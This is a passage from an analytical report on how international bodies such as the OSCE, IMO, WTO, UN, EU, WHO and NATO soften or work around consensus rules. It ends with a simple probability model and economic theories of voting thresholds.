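In these contested cases, the report is due within two weeks of the last appointment. The accused state then has two weeks to comment, and the report goes on the agenda of the next Permanent Council. The council only has to discuss the report, so no member can block its adoption. Benedek stresses that opponents can't stop the process at any point.

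Ukraine's supporters used an even safer method in 2022. They asked Ukraine to invite experts to investigate the invasion on its territory, and Ukraine agreed. As the inviting state, Ukraine could choose all three experts and give them access, so Russia's refusal to cooperate did not reduce the mission to one person. However, Russia could more easily dismiss the experts as Ukraine's choice.

Benedek lists six uses of the mechanism between the invasion and February 2024:

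| When | States behind the request | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, report in April | 45 | effects of the invasion on people in Ukraine |
| 2022, report in July | the same 45 | follow-up, including the killings at Bucha |
| July 2022 | 38 | human rights inside Russia |
| March 2023 | 38 | human rights in Belarus |
| March 2023 | 45 | Russia's transfer and deportation of Ukrainian children |
| February 2024 | 45 | Russia's detention of Ukrainian civilians |

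A group of 45 is far more than the mechanism requires, but it would have been 11 states short of consensus minus one. Some states outside the group may have been neutral and might not have vetoed a suspension, but the 45 could not have assumed that winning over Belarus would be enough.

These investigations can establish facts but cannot force a government to act. Russia and Belarus refused to cooperate and called the mechanism outdated. In March 2024, 41 states formally asked Russia about its response to the 2022 report on its human rights record, and Russia refused to answer.

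A report can still influence decisions outside the OSCE. In 1993 a mission under the mechanism proposed an international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and Benedek credits it with contributing to the UN Security Council's later decision to create one. Another mission that year, on Serbia and Montenegro, produced nothing because the suspended Yugoslav government would not cooperate.

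The OSCE has similar procedures for security. Under one of them, a single state can demand an explanation of unusual military activity. This low threshold let Ukraine question Russia two weeks before the invasion, but Russia ignored the request and boycotted every meeting.

### Approximate consensus

In 1994 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly proposed loosening the consensus requirement for all members instead of removing one state's veto. Under its "approximate consensus", a decision would pass if 90 percent of the members and states providing 90 percent of the funding agreed.

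With today's 57 states, a proposal would need 52 in favour, so six states could block it on numbers alone. Belarus could no longer protect Russia by itself. But experts expected six states to resist expulsion in 2022: Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. If one of them changed sides, the proposal would pass the membership test. If the states also left Russia out of the count, as under consensus minus one, its five allies would be one vote short of blocking the proposal.

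The funding test would let a few large contributors block a decision that nearly every other state supported. This would reassure the governments that provide most of the money, but it would abandon the equality that makes consensus attractive to small states.

Governments never adopted the proposal, and any one of them could have blocked it. Schlager's *The Consensus Rule* suggests greater transparency as a more realistic reform. In 2019 the Parliamentary Assembly had recommended opening Permanent Council meetings to the public, so that any government blocking a decision would be seen doing so. That might discourage casual objections, but it would probably not change Russia's behaviour, since Russia already accepts open blame for its vetoes.

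### What an outvoted state can still do

Zagorski argues that abandoning consensus would not by itself make the OSCE stronger. He asks whether, if a large majority could send a mission, the states that voted against it would have to help pay for it, and whether the mission could enter a country that refused it. If it could not, he thinks such a vote would add little. He also warns that moving further away from consensus might make governments less willing to cooperate.

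Zagorski's argument suits Russia, which has long defended consensus because EU and NATO members and their associates make up nearly 70 percent of the OSCE. But Zagorski, who worked at a Russian state research institute, also wanted the organization's independent institutions to have more freedom and criticized governments that had weakened them. The record largely supports him on missions. Suspending Yugoslavia did not keep observers in Kosovo, and the Moscow Mechanism has not changed Russian conduct.

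He is less convincing on the OSCE's internal business. A majority vote could have given the organization a budget in 2022 and a chair for 2027 without any help from Moscow except its share of the money. Those decisions would have been useful even if they did nothing to restrain Russia.

The greater danger there is the "hostage taking or retaliation" that Schlager warned about in *The Consensus Rule*. She doubted that states would ever give up consensus on the budget, new members or new commitments, so an outvoted state could still block those decisions. A government that lost a vote on a field mission could hold up the whole budget until the others cancelled the mission.

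The OSCE's experience with its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections, suggests she was right to worry. The office can criticize an election without the Permanent Council's permission, but OSCE governments approve its budget and appoint its head by consensus. Zagorski found that the office's critics, unable to take away much of its independence, had tried to restrict election observation and had refused to extend OSCE missions on their own territory. In 2026 Russia cited flat spending on the humanitarian institutions as a reason it had accepted the next year's budget.

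The Moscow Mechanism is better protected from this kind of pressure because the states that request an investigation pay for the experts, their travel and translation. But ODIHR has to pay its own staff who support the experts from a budget that Russia can veto.

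## Rules that require more objections or let the objector stand aside

Consensus minus one fails if the target has even one ally. Other organizations have weakened every member's veto. Some let a text pass unless many members, or all of them, object. Others let a reluctant member stay out of a decision, which gives it less reason to stop the others from going ahead.

### Tacit acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance because its treaties kept going out of date. Under its early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. States amended the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of those amendments received enough acceptances, so states had to write a new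 convention in 1974 to bring them into force.

Under the 1974 convention, silence counts as acceptance. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces Article VIII, which sets out the steps for amending most of the treaty's technical rules:

1. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
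3. The parties then normally have two years to object. The committee can change this period, but not to less than one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise the parties count as having accepted it.
5. Six months later it binds every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections.

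The procedure therefore lets a government opt out, but doing so could cause trouble for its ships in foreign ports, because other governments no longer have to recognize their safety certificates on the matters that the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must still recognize its certificates.

The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. That is slow compared with a NATO silence procedure, but the amendments are binding rules that each country has to write into its own law.

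The tonnage test gives some small states great influence. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register much of the world's shipping, so a few governments could defeat an amendment that most others supported. The Maritime Executive, a shipping magazine, noted in 2025 that states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing.

### The fight over shipping emissions

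The procedure worked quietly for about 50 years, mostly on technical matters. Then IMO's members tried to use it for a charge on greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the agency's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would amend Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. It would limit emissions from ships' fuel, make ships that exceeded the limits pay, and put the money into a fund. The shipowners' association BIMCO pointed out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that support was weaker than the vote suggests, because the United States stayed away from the meeting and many governments abstained.

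The committee met again that October to adopt the framework, which tacit acceptance could have brought into force in late 2027. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, the shipping news service Riviera reported. The drafting group left both options in the text, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), written by the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. ENGINE, which covers marine fuels, put the number of countries that had ratified Annex VI at 108, so the options compare as follows:

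| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A silent government counts as | accepting | not accepting |
| Test by number of parties | fails if 36 object | needs 72 acceptances |
| Test by tonnage | fails if the objectors have half of world tonnage | needs acceptances from states with half of world tonnage |

Suppose 60 governments accepted the framework, 20 objected and 28 did nothing, and the objectors had less than half of the world's tonnage. The framework would take effect under tacit acceptance, but the same responses would leave it 12 governments short under explicit acceptance.

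BIMCO warned that explicit acceptance would make the start date uncertain and might prevent the framework from ever taking effect. The draft required ships to begin monitoring in January 2028, so some duties might have become retroactive by the time enough governments had accepted them.

There was still a fair argument for explicit acceptance, even if its sponsors mainly wanted to stop the framework. A fund that collects large sums from shipowners is very different from a normal technical amendment, and SOLAS itself requires two-thirds of the parties to explicitly accept changes to its articles or general provisions. States agreed to let silence bind them on technical rules, and some could reasonably say they had never agreed to it for something like a tax.

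Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, thought the choice of procedure had sharpened the divide between delegates. The delegates never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting, and the committee voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. BIMCO took some comfort that the committee had not set a precedent for abandoning tacit acceptance.

The pause did not produce agreement. At the committee's spring 2026 session, the United States, with Russia's support, repeated its demand for explicit acceptance. According to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favour of using the framework as the basis for further work and 51 in favour of reopening it. The researchers saw this as a recovery for the framework, since 15 countries had moved towards it and only two away. But adoption requires two-thirds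 of the parties voting, and 59 out of 110 is well short of that.

The next session opened in London on 30 November 2026. Organizers had reserved its last day, 4 December, to resume the adjourned meeting and vote on adoption. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported on the opening day that the regular committee would use that day instead. The last round of preparatory talks had produced no agreed text, and several delegations now argued that mandatory payments did not belong in Annex VI.

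The committee eventually approved a weaker outline as the basis for more talks in April 2027. The outline replaces two tiers of emission targets with a single tier that would split later, and leaves the figures open. Shipowners could also invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the measures would now start in 2029 at the earliest, and that even the weaker version might not win a majority. Tonga complained that the outline only postponed the main fights until the next session. The original framework technically remains available, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thought it increasingly unlikely to be adopted in that form.

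Tacit acceptance protects a text only after the members have adopted it, and they never adopted the framework. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have stopped it alone, but IMO's higher threshold meant it had to find dozens of partners. It spent the summer of 2025 campaigning for them, amid what The Maritime Executive described as growing reports of bullying. A small state could hardly have done the same. A rule that requires many objections therefore weakens the vetoes of small states much more than those of powerful ones.

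### Reverse consensus at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further and made some decisions almost automatic. Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under an earlier agreement, the GATT. A panel of experts ruled on each complaint, but the ruling had no force until the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it by objecting. The European Community did this twice in the early 1990s, when panels ruled against its restrictions on banana imports.

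The WTO's dispute rules use reverse consensus, meaning that a decision passes unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. Under Article 16.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the members adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless one side appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. Article 17.14 sets a similar rule for reports from the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, with a limit of 30 days. Reverse consensus also applies to creating a panel and to authorizing retaliation against a country that ignores a ruling.

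A losing government can block a report only if every other member agrees to reject it, including the government that won. No winner has ever agreed, so every report that reached the vote has passed. In practice, the members have handed the decision to the judges, though they still formally make it together.

That made the choice of judges far more important, but WTO members still chose them by ordinary consensus. Article 2.4 of the dispute rules requires consensus for any decision that has no special rule, and there was none for appointments. The Appellate Body had seven seats, its judges served four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal.

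The United States came to believe that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers. It complained that the judges missed their deadlines, treated their past rulings as binding precedent and created obligations that governments had never negotiated. Because it couldn't block the judges' reports, it began blocking appointments. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, and from 2017 the Trump administration stopped the selection of new members. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and her term ended in November 2020.

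A losing government can now block a report by appealing against it, which restores the veto that reverse consensus had abolished. Under Article 16.4, members cannot consider a report for adoption until the appeal is over, and the appeal never ends because the court has no judges. The United States appealed in this way within days, in a steel dispute with India, and others followed, including Indonesia after it lost a case about its ban on nickel ore exports.

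By early 2025 a group of 130 members had asked more than 80 times to begin filling the seats, and the United States had refused each time. Some trade lawyers argued that the WTO's General Council could lawfully have appointed judges by majority vote. The members never tried this, perhaps because they feared that the United States would leave the WTO or that they would later be outvoted themselves.

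The European Union, China, Canada and others set up their own appeals system in 2020 under a clause in the dispute rules that allows arbitration. The system works, but only between governments that have joined, and the United States has not.

The failure was partly due to drafting, because the negotiators protected the last step of a dispute from vetoes but not an earlier one. They could have let judges stay until the members agreed on successors, or applied reverse consensus to a shortlist from an independent panel. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted either in 1994, and a government that dislikes the judges this much might also have ignored their rulings.

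### Getting off the UN's Al-Qaida list

The UN Security Council later applied the same idea to individuals. Its Al-Qaida sanctions committee, which now also covers Islamic State, can freeze a person's assets and ban them from travelling. Once the committee had put someone on its sanctions list, any one member could keep them there indefinitely by vetoing their removal.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's sanctions list since October 2001, challenged the freezing of his assets in Europe. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights, partly because he had no effective way to contest the evidence. The Security Council responded in 2009 with an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. Resolution 1989 gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force in 2011.

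When the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they can't agree, any member can send the case to the Security Council, and the sanctions stay in place while the Council decides. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after a review.

The right to take a case to the Council is the obvious weak point, because the five permanent members have vetoes there. But in the procedure's first decade, no member used this right, and the committee never overturned a recommendation to remove someone. A member that wanted to keep a person on the list would have had to take up the case openly, against an official who had examined the evidence. The default also mattered, because the person came off the list if members did nothing.

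As at the WTO, the automatic step depends on someone holding a post. The office was vacant for almost a year after the second Ombudsperson left in August 2017, so nobody could issue the recommendations that start the 60 days. The procedure also covers only this list, and people under most other UN sanctions still need a committee's consensus to be removed.

### Constructive abstention in the EU

Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union softens the EU's unanimity rule for foreign policy by allowing constructive abstention. A member that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must avoid any action likely to impede it. The other members must respect its position. The decision fails if the members abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the member states and represent at least a third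 of the EU's population.

Governments created constructive abstention in the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997 and then hardly used it. Cyprus used it in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognize. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made the rule more useful. In February 2022 the EU agreed to pay for weapons for Ukraine from a common fund. Neutral Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained constructively and put their share of the money into non-lethal supplies such as fuel and medical equipment. That October, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary also abstained constructively from a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers, which went ahead without Hungary.

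Constructive abstention suits a government that doesn't want to take part but doesn't mind if the others do. Austria, for example, could stay out of arming Ukraine without stopping others from doing it. Article 41 of the treaty also excuses the abstainer from helping to pay for a military operation.

The rule's weakness, however, is that the reluctant member always decides whether to abstain. In May 2023 Hungary began blocking further payments from the same fund, partly because Ukraine had put a Hungarian bank on a list of companies it accused of supporting the war. Hungary could have abstained, as it had over the training mission, but it wanted something in return, and abstaining would have given up its bargaining power.

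Leaders have sometimes improvised a similar result. In December 2023, EU leaders needed unanimity to open membership talks with Ukraine. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed the talks but left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to them. He could then say at home that he had not supported the decision, even though he had not vetoed it. The same night, he blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine.

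### Opting out of health rules

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives its members a stronger right to stay out. Its International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on how countries detect and report disease outbreaks. Under Article 22 of WHO's constitution, such regulations take effect for every member after the World Health Assembly adopts them, except for members that reject them or enter reservations within a set period. Enough objections defeat an IMO amendment for everyone, whereas rejections of a WHO amendment, however many, exempt only the countries that make them.

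After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments spent two years negotiating amendments to the regulations and adopted them by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alert called the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations, and set up arrangements to help poorer countries pay for doing so. WHO formally notified governments that September, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to opt out.

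The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the text was vague and would give WHO too much influence over American health policy. WHO answered that it had no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September.

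Under a consensus rule with no opt-out, the new American government might have been able to hold up the whole package. Joe Biden's administration had joined the consensus in 2024, so the case also shows that an opt-out can work when a government changes between adoption and entry into force. The United States avoided applying rules it disliked without delaying the other countries.

This is only a partial success for disease control. Countries that accepted the amendments now work under them, while the United States remains under an older version of the regulations. An outbreak there could still threaten everyone else, who would have to rely on the United States' earlier promises to report it. An opt-out does the least harm when the remaining members can get most of the benefit by themselves.

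### Cancún and Doha

At two UN climate conferences, the chair declared consensus despite an objection, without using any special rule. The countries in the UN climate convention have disagreed about a rule for ordinary voting since their first conference in 1995 and have never adopted one. Each conference so far has worked by consensus instead, which the convention does not define.

At the climate conference in Cancún, Mexico, which ended early on 11 December 2010, nearly every delegation supported a package that included a fund for poorer countries and a goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Bolivia's chief negotiator, Pablo Solón, objected that the promised emissions cuts were so weak that they would allow up to 4°C of warming, and made clear that Bolivia did not join the consensus. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not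 mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. She recorded Bolivia's objection and adopted the package, to loud applause.

Two years later in Doha, Qatar, the countries in the Kyoto Protocol had to agree on a second round of emission limits. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine objected to restrictions on surplus emission allowances, which they had in large numbers because their industries had shrunk in the 1990s. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, gavelled the texts through one after another without letting Russia stop him. When Russia protested immediately afterwards, Al-Attiyah said he would record its view in the conference report.

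Both presidents were wrong under the ordinary UN meaning of consensus, and Bolivia's objection was clearly formal. Espinosa's defenders can reply that the convention's parties had never adopted this definition and that the chair had to interpret the rules somehow. The other governments later treated the Cancún decisions as valid, and Bolivia never went to the International Court of Justice, though it had talked of doing so. This conduct makes the decisions hard to undo, but it doesn't show that the chair had the power to make them.

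The Doha case is harder to defend because a lawful alternative existed. Article 20 of the Kyoto Protocol lets its parties adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority when all efforts at consensus have failed. Al-Attiyah could have called a vote and would very probably have won it. Governments may have preferred that he gavel the decision through because many didn't want to start voting on climate agreements, but doing so left Russia with a real grievance.

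Russia acted on that grievance at a meeting in Bonn in June 2013. With Belarus and Ukraine, it refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's two standing committees unless the committee discussed how the conferences make decisions. The other parties refused, and the committee lost nearly two weeks of work. Schlager later warned about this kind of retaliation in the OSCE.

Neither president forced much on the objector. The Cancún package was largely political, and the Doha amendment bound only countries that ratified it. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The presidents were probably able to override the objections because they imposed so little. Had they tried to bind Bolivia or Russia to a burdensome duty, either state could have refused to comply and pointed to a serious flaw in the decision.

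In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed a formal rule that would let countries vote if they could not reach consensus. The others did not adopt it. A chair can therefore still overrule a lone objector, but nobody can know beforehand how many objectors a chair will feel able to ignore, or whether a powerful country would be treated as Bolivia was.

### Proposals to change NATO's rule

Several writers want NATO to borrow from these rules. The boldest plan would let the allies override a small number of objectors. In *As NATO grows, it needs new ways to expedite its decisions*, Straus (2023) suggests doing this through either consensus minus any one or two allies or a weighted vote with a high threshold. He credits both ideas to David Abshire, a former US ambassador to NATO, and James Baker, a former secretary of state.

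Under Straus's plan, the Secretary General would first put a text under silence as usual, and the allies would use the new method only if someone broke silence unreasonably. He expects they would seldom need it, because an objector would settle early to avoid losing its bargaining power. This is plausible. The objector would be in a position like Malta's in 1983, when the other CSCE states were ready to go ahead without it. But Straus doesn't say who would decide whether an objection was unreasonable, and the objector would surely dispute that judgment.

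He also argues that NATO has done something like this before. In the 1980s some allies put their reservations in footnotes to joint texts, which he calls "consensus-minus-one". But those allies agreed to let the texts go ahead, so the footnotes were closer to constructive abstention and are no precedent for overriding an ally that refuses to stand aside. His other example is NATO's use of a committee without France, but France had chosen not to sit on it.

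Straus has a better case on the law. He reports that Theodore Achilles, one of the main drafters of NATO's treaty, told him the drafters had deliberately left the Council free to set its own rules. This shows that the allies could change the rule by agreement. Straus goes further and suggests that they might accept "a minor discontinuity" and change it without consensus. Their position would then be much like the chair's in Doha, except that the decisions at stake could involve war.

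In their Atlantic Council article, the former American and British officials Eric Edelman, David Manning and Franklin Miller propose the change only for an attack on an ally. They imagine several hundred Russian soldiers without insignia seizing a city in a NATO country while larger forces gather at the border. The victim invokes Article 5, the collective defence clause, but an ally whose leader is close to Moscow refuses to agree. The others could still help the victim as a separate coalition, but without NATO's command arrangements, and Russia would use the delay to send in its army.

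That is a serious danger, and Straus likewise refuses to make an exception for Article 5. He points out that each ally would still choose how to help, so an outvoted government would not have to send troops and would lose less from an override than it first appears. But the objector would still be fighting alongside an alliance at war against its wishes, or at least hosting its headquarters, and Russia might not respect the distinction.

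Other proposals would keep consensus for the most important decisions. In 2010 a group of experts advising NATO's Secretary General, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, looked for ways to speed up decisions. According to *To Protect the Pledge*, the group recommended keeping consensus for Article 5 commitments, budgets, new missions and new members, and giving allies a way to register concerns on lesser matters without a veto. It also thought that lower committees should not reopen or delay what the allies had already agreed, and that only the North Atlantic Council could approve any departure from consensus.

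In the same article, Nathan Dial also proposes smaller groups inside NATO. Once ten or more allies showed interest in a problem, the Secretary General could form them into a committee with a fixed task and an end date, and have NATO's supreme commander draw up a plan for their forces. Allies outside the committee would receive briefings but have no say over its daily work. They could join later by contributing at least half of their normal share of troops. For an operation of 10,000 troops, Dial puts France's minimum at about 320. The requirement is meant to keep out governments that would join only to obstruct.

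Letting willing allies form a committee would have avoided the 2003 quarrel over planning Turkey's defence, since the committee could have started work while France, Germany and Belgium stayed out. This arrangement helps less with NATO's common money and equipment, which belong to all the allies. Ten governments might also commit the alliance's reputation to something that the other 22 opposed.

In NATO Defense College's *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?* (2016), Loren Traugutt replies that consensus makes the alliance strong. He argues that a unanimous decision is more credible than any majority decision could be, and that long consultations keep the allies out of operations they would later regret. He would make only minor adjustments to the rule. His claim that it "has always worked" is too generous, given 2003, but the critics have the harder task of showing that an alliance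 would hold together after going to war despite a member's objection. They must also answer Michel's point about the US Congress.

NATO has let an objector stand aside without changing its consensus rule. In Budapest in June 2024, Orbán agreed not to block the alliance's plan to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine, and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg agreed that Hungary would provide neither money nor personnel. The allies approved the plan at their Washington summit the next month. Orbán wanted a concession that the other allies could accept, but no exemption would satisfy the pro-Russian leader in the Atlantic Council's scenario, who wants the alliance to fail.

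## How each rule changes the chance of a decision

A simple probability model gives a rough idea of how much each rule can help. Suppose a chair puts a final text to n members, who can only accept it or object. Each member objects with the same probability, p, whatever the others do.

Real negotiations break all of these assumptions. The model is still useful, because dropping them one at a time shows which of them matter.

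### Independent objections

Consensus succeeds only if all n members stay silent. If each objects independently with probability p, the chance of that is (1−p)^n. No one has measured p for any of these bodies, but suppose, for illustration, that each member would object to one text in 20. Consensus would then succeed 54 percent of the time with 12 members, but only 19 percent with 32, NATO's present size, even though each member is no more likely to object.

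Under a "minus any one" rule, a text also passes when exactly one member objects. The chance that a particular member is the only one to object is p(1−p)^(n−1). Since it could be any of the n members, the rule adds np(1−p)^(n−1) to the chance that the text passes. That chance rises from 54 to 88 percent with 12 members, and from 19 to 52 percent with 32.

The OSCE form needs a separate calculation because the accused state is almost sure to object. If it is certain to, consensus is impossible. If that state is left out, the chance of a decision is (1−p)^(n−1), or 57 percent with 12 members. "Minus any one" would not raise this chance, because the accused state would use up the one objection it allows.

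The 57 percent figure assumes that the accused state has no ally among the other 11. If it has one with an even chance of objecting, the figure drops to 30 percent. If the ally is certain to object, as diplomats expected of Belarus, the figure drops to zero.

A silence procedure keeps the consensus formula, but objecting in writing is a burden, so p should be lower. If p falls from 5 to 2 percent, consensus succeeds 78 percent of the time with 12 members and 52 percent with 32.

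| Rule | Chance that one member objects | 12 members | 32 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 5% | 54% | 19% |
| Minus any one | 5% | 88% | 52% |
| Silence procedure | 2% | 78% | 52% |
| Consensus, accused state certain to object | 5% for the others | 0% | 0% |
| OSCE form, accused state left out | 5% for the others | 57% | 20% |

These figures are for a single decision. If a plan needs fresh consent at three stages, 12 members who each have a 5 percent chance of objecting at each stage would approve all three only 16 percent of the time. NATO therefore had good reason in 1999 to ask its members to approve phases of the bombing rather than each target.

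### Objections withheld and objections missed

Whether the drop from 5 to 2 percent is purely a gain depends on why members kept quiet. With 12 members, no one has any objection to 54 percent of texts, but the silence procedure passes 78 percent. The additional 24 percent, nearly a third of everything the body adopts, are texts that at least one member would have objected to at a meeting but didn't object to in writing.

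A silence procedure works as intended when members stay silent because their objections are weak. But a member that seriously opposes a proposal may also miss the deadline, and the body may discover this only when that member fails to carry out the decision.

Suppose two of the missing three percentage points come from weak objections and one comes from serious objections that members missed. Then 69 percent of texts face no serious objection. The procedure's real gain is the rise from 54 to 69 percent, and the other 9 points are mistakes. A longer deadline should prevent some of those mistakes while keeping most of the gain, since a government with a weak objection would still have to put it in writing.

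A government may know something useful about a proposal's flaws without caring enough to block it, and a silence procedure gives that government little reason to speak up. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe argue for majority rule with veto power, which they think combines majority rule's advantage in pooling what members know with unanimity's protection of minorities.

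### When objections come in groups

Allies often object together. Suppose the 12 members form six pairs, and the two members of a pair always act alike. Each pair has a 5 percent chance of objecting, so each government is as likely to object as before. Consensus now succeeds 74 percent of the time, up from 54, because the objections fall on fewer texts. "Minus any one" also gives 74 percent, because no member ever objects alone. "Minus any two", which allows the body to override both members of a pair, would raise the figure to 97 percent.

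One member can also account for a large share of the objections, as Hungary has in the European Union. *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the political scientist Michal Ovádek had counted 48 national vetoes of EU decisions by March 2026. Hungary cast 21 of them, and Poland was next with seven.

If one of 12 members objects 49 percent of the time and the other 11 object 1 percent of the time each, the average is still 5 percent. Consensus then succeeds 46 percent of the time, less often than when every member objects 5 percent of the time, while "minus any one" succeeds 95 percent of the time. The "minus any one" rule therefore helps most when a single member habitually objects, and it does not help when two allies firmly object together.

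An earlier version of the tally, in Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*, listed 44 reported vetoes by 15 states across 36 issues since June 2011. At least 28 of those issues must have attracted only one veto each, but that count would overstate how many a "minus any one" rule could clear. Ovádek warns that governments also keep quiet when they know another will veto. Once a single veto was no longer enough, some of these governments would have to object openly. In the model, changing the rule would therefore raise p.

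The probability p that a member objects also varies from one text to another. In the 193-member UN General Assembly, even a 1 percent chance of objection per member would let through only about one text in seven, yet members adopted 20 texts by silence in the first seven weeks of the 2020 procedure. The list in the Assembly's *Decision 74/571* (2020) helps explain this, since it includes such items as financial reports and audited accounts. For such texts p must be close to zero, and no single value could describe both them and the disputed draft on electronic voting.

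### Decision costs and the cost of losing

A high chance of adoption isn't always desirable, because some proposals deserve to fail. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock addressed this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of how people would choose rules for collective decisions. They set out the core of their argument in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, which is available on Econlib.

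A person choosing a rule has to consider both the harm from decisions that others make against that person's interests, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs, and the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. The time and effort rise with the number required, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. It may be close to unanimity where a decision could do someone severe damage. Most ordinary business calls for a lower threshold, and Buchanan and Tullock found no reason to think that a simple majority is special.

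The same reasoning applies to the 12-member example with equal, independent members, where "minus any one" passes an extra 34 percent of texts. A given member would support most of these (about 31 percent of all texts) and be the lone opponent of the rest (about 3 percent). If it can't predict which texts it will oppose, it should accept the new rule as long as a defeat harms it less than 11 times as much as a decision it supports benefits it. The rule therefore makes sense for an office budget, but a member could be badly harmed by losing a decision about war.

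Buchanan and Tullock admit that their argument does not hold when people can predict which coalition they will be in. In the example where one member objects 49 percent of the time, the others would override that member on 44 percent of all texts, while it would benefit from an override of someone else on only 5 percent. It therefore has a strong reason to refuse the change, and in a consensus body it can block the change alone.

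They also explain why decision costs rise so sharply as the rule approaches unanimity. When everyone must agree, nobody else can replace a member's consent, so each member can hold out for most of the benefit. If only some members must agree, the others can respond to a holdout by seeking another member's consent instead.

Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of American towns where a fifth of nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation has to consider that too few neighbours may join the protest, in which case refusing could leave the owner with nothing. Under unanimity, the same owner could keep asking for more.

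This suggests that a "minus any one" rule could lower p as well as tolerate one objection, because a government that was only bargaining would settle early, as Straus expected at NATO. Ovádek's hidden opponents would raise p. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the body's usual objector is really alone.

### When nobody can enforce the decision

Buchanan and Tullock were mainly thinking of citizens under a government that can make the losers of a vote comply. International organizations usually can't force their members to comply. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli argue that this explains why so many of these organizations require unanimity. In their model each member is either for or against an action, so unanimity and consensus are the same.

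Their 2003 working paper of the same title gives the full argument. Each government privately learns whether an action would benefit it, votes, and then decides whether to do what the group has agreed. The action works only if every member takes part, as with a common external tariff that one member could undermine by charging less.

If this happens only once, unanimity is the best the members can achieve. A government that voted against the action would lose by taking part, so it stays out and the action fails. A unanimous decision avoids this problem because every government that has to act wants to.

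When members expect to make many decisions together, a lower threshold can work. An outvoted government may comply now to keep the benefits of later cooperation. Maggi and Morelli write the condition as

θ_H − B ≤ δU/(1−δ)

where B is the benefit of the action and θ_H is its cost to an opponent, so the left side is what an outvoted government saves by refusing. U is the average value of one decision to a member under the rule in question, before it knows which side it will be on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next decision compared with this one. The right side is therefore the value of all future cooperation, which the government would lose by defecting.

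The condition is easier to judge with numbers from the earlier example, in which each of 12 members has a 5 percent chance of opposing each action. If a supporter gains 1 and an opponent loses 8, the group gains 3 overall when there is one opponent, so it should act, but loses 6 when there are two, so it shouldn't. "Minus any one" is then the best rule if members always comply, and it is worth about 0.63 per decision to each member. But an outvoted member can avoid losing 8 by refusing to comply. It will comply only if it expects about 13 more decisions of the same kind, or more if it discounts the future. Thirteen decisions take about three months in a body that decides every week, but 13 years in one that decides once a year, which is longer than most governments last.

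Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rules, including supermajorities, where governments are stable and decisions frequent. They also expect a body to use unanimity for high-stakes matters and majorities for technical ones, because the temptation to defect grows with the stakes. The EU roughly fits this pattern: it uses unanimity for foreign policy and for admitting new members, and majority voting for most other business.

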